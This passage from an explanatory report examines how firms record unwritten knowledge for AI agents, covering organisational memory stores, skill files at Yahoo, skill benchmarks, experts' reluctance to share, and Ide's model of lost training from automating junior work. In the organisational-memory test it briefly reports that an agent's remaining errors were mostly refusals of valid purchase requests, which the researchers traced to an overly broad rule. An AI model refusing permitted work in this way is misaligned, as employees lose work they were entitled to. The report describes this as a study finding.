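None of the 42 tasks comes from customer service, and few firms have close to 317 million judgements to learn from. People's judgements are not always a reliable standard either. Spangher and colleagues cite research in which food-safety inspectors applying the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. A firm that reserves its hardest cases for experienced staff may need them to compare their decisions, which would also give a model better examples to learn from.

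## Recording a company's unwritten knowledge for agents

The usual reply to worries about unwritten knowledge is that a firm can write it down for its agents or let them learn it on the job. Companies tried writing it down in the 1980s, when developers of expert systems interviewed specialists and turned their answers into stored rules. *The Paradox of Professional Input* (Ganuthula and Balaraman, 2025) recounts that specialists often struggled to explain the intuitive parts of their work. The resulting systems covered narrow fields and needed a lot of maintenance. Extracting the rules was so slow that developers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

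Language models ease this bottleneck because they can read the calls, chats and tickets that people produce as they work, which rule-writers never had time to do. A refund team that handles 1,000 requests a month creates 12,000 records a year. At three minutes each, a person would need 600 hours to read them. A language model could read them all within a day and list every case in which staff departed from the policy. Staff also teach a model when they label examples, correct its drafts or explain why they overrode it, and Ganuthula and Balaraman point out that they often do this in the course of ordinary work. A representative who rewrites a stiff reply shows what tone she prefers without having to describe it. The software company's best representatives also taught by example when an assistant learned from their chats.

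Patterns in the records can still mislead. Suppose the supervisor approved 47 of 50 late refunds for customers of more than five years. A model might propose approving all such requests, but representatives may have asked her only about customers they expected her to favour and refused the rest themselves. Somebody who knows the work has to check the proposed rule. If the model proposes 2,000 rules and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take about 167 hours of experts' time, so the firm would still be partly limited by how much time its experts have.

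### Organisational memory

In *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026) propose a shared store of company rules that all of a firm's agents consult. They work for SAP Signavio, which sells software for managing business processes. In their main example, an agent must decide what to do with an invoice that doesn't match the order. One document allows price differences below €250 for preferred suppliers. Another requires every mismatch involving medical equipment to go to compliance staff, whatever the amount. According to an internal article, one subsidiary chooses the responsible specialist by plant, not by product. The agent may need all three rules to handle one invoice correctly.

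The proposed system works in five steps:

1. Software splits company documents into "process atoms", each containing a single rule.
2. It tags each atom with the processes, departments and objects the rule concerns.
3. A program called the Global Curator checks the new atoms for quality and looks for duplicates of existing atoms or conflicts with them.
4. A human expert accepts, edits or rejects the proposed changes.
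5. When an agent starts a task, it describes the task to a retriever, which narrows down the atoms by tag, picks the relevant ones and adds them to the agent's context.

An atom about the coffee grinder shop's courier might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Correct the courier's delivery dates |
| Source | Interview with a senior representative |
| Applies to | Refund requests for parcels sent with this courier |
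| Action | Add four days to the recorded delivery date before applying the 30-day limit |
| Purpose | The courier marks parcels as delivered when they reach its local depot |

To test the idea, the researchers wrote nine documents for an imaginary company. Five contained a total of 11 purchasing rules, and the other four were distractions from departments such as human resources. An agent received each of ten employee requests four times. Each time, it had to create a correct purchase request or refuse if the employee's request broke a rule.

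| What the agent could use | Correct with GPT-4.1 | Correct with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company documents | 30% | 30% |
| The five passages most similar to the request | 70% | 80% |
| Organisational memory | 88% | 95% |

Searching for similar passages missed rules that apply to every purchase. When an employee asked for notebooks without naming a cost centre, the agent created the request anyway, because the finance policy requiring one doesn't resemble a request for notebooks. The memory supplied such rules. Its remaining errors were mainly refusals of valid requests, which the researchers traced to an atom the software had made too broad.

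The test provides little evidence about unwritten knowledge, because all 11 rules were already in writing. Kirchdorfer and colleagues suggest that the store could also draw on corrections that staff make repeatedly, but they tested only documents. They also didn't compare the system with an agent that reads everything because, they say, real companies have too many documents. With nine documents, that comparison would have been easy, and it would have shown whether splitting them into atoms helps or whether the similarity search was just a weak baseline. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown the system works with many overlapping policies, conflicting sources or old documentation, which is where a large company would need it most.

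### Skill files

A skill file contains instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with programs for the agent to run. Anthropic published a standard format in December 2025, and other AI companies adopted it. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes how Yahoo used skill files to give coding agents its rules on matters such as cloud access and security. Staff first write down what the company knows, then condense it into short instructions. The agent program adds a skill to the model's context when a task calls for it.

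At first the program loads only the name and description of each skill, which take about 100 tokens per skill (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads). It loads a skill's full instructions, ideally under 5,000 tokens, when a task matches the description. Yahoo had 87 skills, so the names and descriptions would take about 8,700 tokens, whereas loading everything could take up to 435,000. A skill can also name the skill to use next, so that an agent creates a cloud resource and then secures it.

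Yahoo mainly rewrote existing guides and policies, but its engineers could also report a skill that gave wrong or incomplete advice. They filed 26 reports in the first 57 days. Such reports can add undocumented rules to the collection, but only when somebody notices a failure and sees what the agent lacked.

Of the 67 engineers who answered Yahoo's survey, 40 were active users of the skills. They estimated that the skills saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. Of these users, 60% found their assistant noticeably or dramatically better with the skills than with the company's search tools alone. These are impressions. Of the 40 users, 21 worked in the business unit that maintained the skills, although Bakal found no significant difference between their answers and the others'. Half of the active users also received a more capable model during the survey period. The developers in METR's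 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so the 2.6-hour estimate needs checking against measured times.

Controlled tests provide firmer evidence that skills help. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills prepared by people raised success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points compared with using none. In *Knowledge or Calculator* (2026), a test of financial work, such skills raised the average score from 0.366 to 0.528. The gain was 0.278 for building investment portfolios, where the skills included ready-made calculation programs, but only 0.054 for fundamental analysis. Much of the benefit therefore came from better software rather than expert judgement.

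Adding more text can make an agent's results worse. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, reports that focused instructions raised success on SkillsBench by 18.8 points, while exhaustive documentation lowered it by 2.9. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites tests on software projects in which skills helped little and sometimes made results worse by conflicting with the project's own context. *SkillJuror* (2026) notes that an agent may also choose the wrong skill when the collection is large.

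### Agents that write their own instructions

Agents could save experts time by writing the skills themselves. In SkillsBench, success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with self-written skills than with none, and in the finance test self-written skills made almost no difference. But *SkillsBench* had agents write the skills before attempting the task, so the agents had no experience to record.

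*SkillOS* (2026) comes closer to learning on the job. It trains a small model to manage a collection of lessons from earlier tasks. Agents that used the collection did better than agents with no memory or other kinds of memory. The tasks included simulated online shopping and reasoning problems, which a program can score immediately. A refund agent seldom gets such clear feedback, so it may save the wrong lesson.

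### What recording misses

All these methods depend on records of the knowledge, or at least of its effects, so they miss anything that colleagues only tell each other in person. The firm could record more conversations, but staff might then make their frankest remarks only where they aren't being recorded.

Recorded knowledge also becomes outdated. When a company changes its own policy, whoever issues the new document can update the knowledge store, and every agent then follows the new rule. But the courier may not tell the shop when it starts scanning parcels at the customer's door. The agent would keep adding four days to each delivery date and paying refunds that customers requested too late. Those customers would not complain, so the mistake could last for months. The shop could set a review date for each atom, but the reviewer would still need to know how the courier worked.

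### Why experts might hold back

Experts may not want to hand over what they know. Ganuthula and Balaraman argue that professionals who help an AI system copy their judgement may speed up the automation of their own work. Suppose a representative believes that explaining how she handles exceptions would raise her chance of losing her job from 5% to 15%, and that losing it would cost her $20,000. Explaining then costs her $2,000 on average, so a $200 bonus won't persuade her. Kathryn Sullivan, for example, helped test the Commonwealth Bank's voice bot before the bank tried to cut her job.

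Silence protects an expert only if few other people know the same thing. If five representatives know about the courier, any one of them can reveal it. An expert can also hold back more easily in an interview than in her daily work, where she has to correct the AI's drafts and it may learn from each correction. Ganuthula and Balaraman don't measure how often experts hold back or what happens to those who share, so the size of the problem is unknown.

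A firm that paid staff for each rule they recorded would face the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, because rules are easier to count than to judge. Staff would probably record many obvious ones. A guarantee that nobody will lose their job because of what they explain might work better, if staff believe it.

### Ide's model of lost training

Even if today's experts explained everything they could, firms would need new experts later. Enrique Ide's 2025 model of how automating junior work affects their training assumes that:

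- People work for two periods of about 20 years, first as novices and then as experts.
- Experts need routine tasks done, which either novices or machines can do.
- Novices absorb experts' tacit knowledge by working beside them.
- Novices can't borrow against their future skill, and wages can't fall below zero, so they can pay for their training only with their labour.

The third assumption has some support. Emanuel and colleagues found that younger engineers at a large American firm received more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues.

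In the model, an expert who replaces novices with machines immediately produces more. Fewer people then learn from her, so the next generation of experts is less skilled and has less to pass on. She doesn't bear that loss, because the novices can't pay her enough to keep them on. Firms therefore automate more entry-level work than is best for the economy as a whole.

Ide's estimate of the effect on output can be written as

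output with AI ÷ output without AI = (1 + G) × (1 − a·x^(1/θ))^(θt/20)

Here G is the immediate gain from AI, a is the share of entry-level work it automates, and t is the number of years since that automation. Ide sets x, the share of economic growth that comes from passing on knowledge rather than innovation, at 65%, and θ, how widely experts differ in skill, at 0.5.

If AI automates 30% of entry-level work, the second bracket is 1 − 0.3 × 0.65², or 0.873. After 20 years, its exponent is 0.5, so the result is 0.934. That cancels an immediate gain of 7%, since 1.07 × 0.934 is almost exactly 1. Ide took the immediate gains from a cautious forecast by Daron Acemoglu and a more optimistic one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and assumed that AI arrives in 2035.

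| | Cautious forecast | Optimistic forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level work automated | 5% | 30% |
| Immediate gain in output | 0.71% | 7% |
| Later loss of annual growth | 0.05 points | 0.35 points |
| Immediate gain used up by | 2050 | 2055 |
| Output in 2100, compared with no AI | −2.7% | −14.2% |

The economy still grows in both cases. If output would otherwise rise by 2% a year, then under the optimistic forecast it would reach about 3.1 times its 2035 level by 2100, instead of 3.6 times. The loss depends heavily on uncertain inputs. With 30% of entry-level work automated, setting θ at 0.28 cuts the annual loss from 0.35 points to about 0.10, while raising x to 80% increases it to 0.54.

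The calculation's main weakness is the assumption that AI delivers one gain in 2035 and then stops improving. AI models now improve within months, so the dates and percentages are poor forecasts, though the mechanism could still operate.

In a later version of the model, growth slows even if every novice keeps a job, because the best experts take on fewer novices and more novices learn from weaker experts. Payroll records show fewer young workers in exposed occupations, but they can't be used to detect this change because they don't include whom the remaining young workers work with.

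### When AI assistance offsets the loss

Ide also considers an AI assistant that advises experts. The assistant raises anyone less skilled to its own level, which partly makes up for missed training. But novices who expect this help later have less reason to learn, and Ide assumes that watching an expert use the assistant teaches them only to consult it.

This drawback disappears if the assistant can explain its advice well enough for novices to learn from it. AI could also become the better source of growth if it kept improving faster than people would have passed on their knowledge. The danger is an assistant that improves quickly, leads people to stop learning from each other, and then stalls. The later version adds that automating tasks that novices learn nothing from does no harm, and that the best experts might train more people if automation let them run more projects.

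Evidence on whether people learn from AI is mixed. The software company's representatives kept some of their speed when their assistant broke down. But in a 2026 experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that people randomly assigned to use AI acquired fewer skills. A worker who would otherwise have had little help may learn something from an assistant, but still learn less than by doing the work unaided.

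A firm can also choose to keep some junior work. In the earlier refund example, software handled 900 ordinary requests a month at $0.50 each. Giving 90 of those requests to juniors at $6 each would cost an extra $495 a month, plus the time of the senior representative who sat with the juniors. If a junior left for a competitor once she was good at the job, the shop would lose what it had spent on training her.
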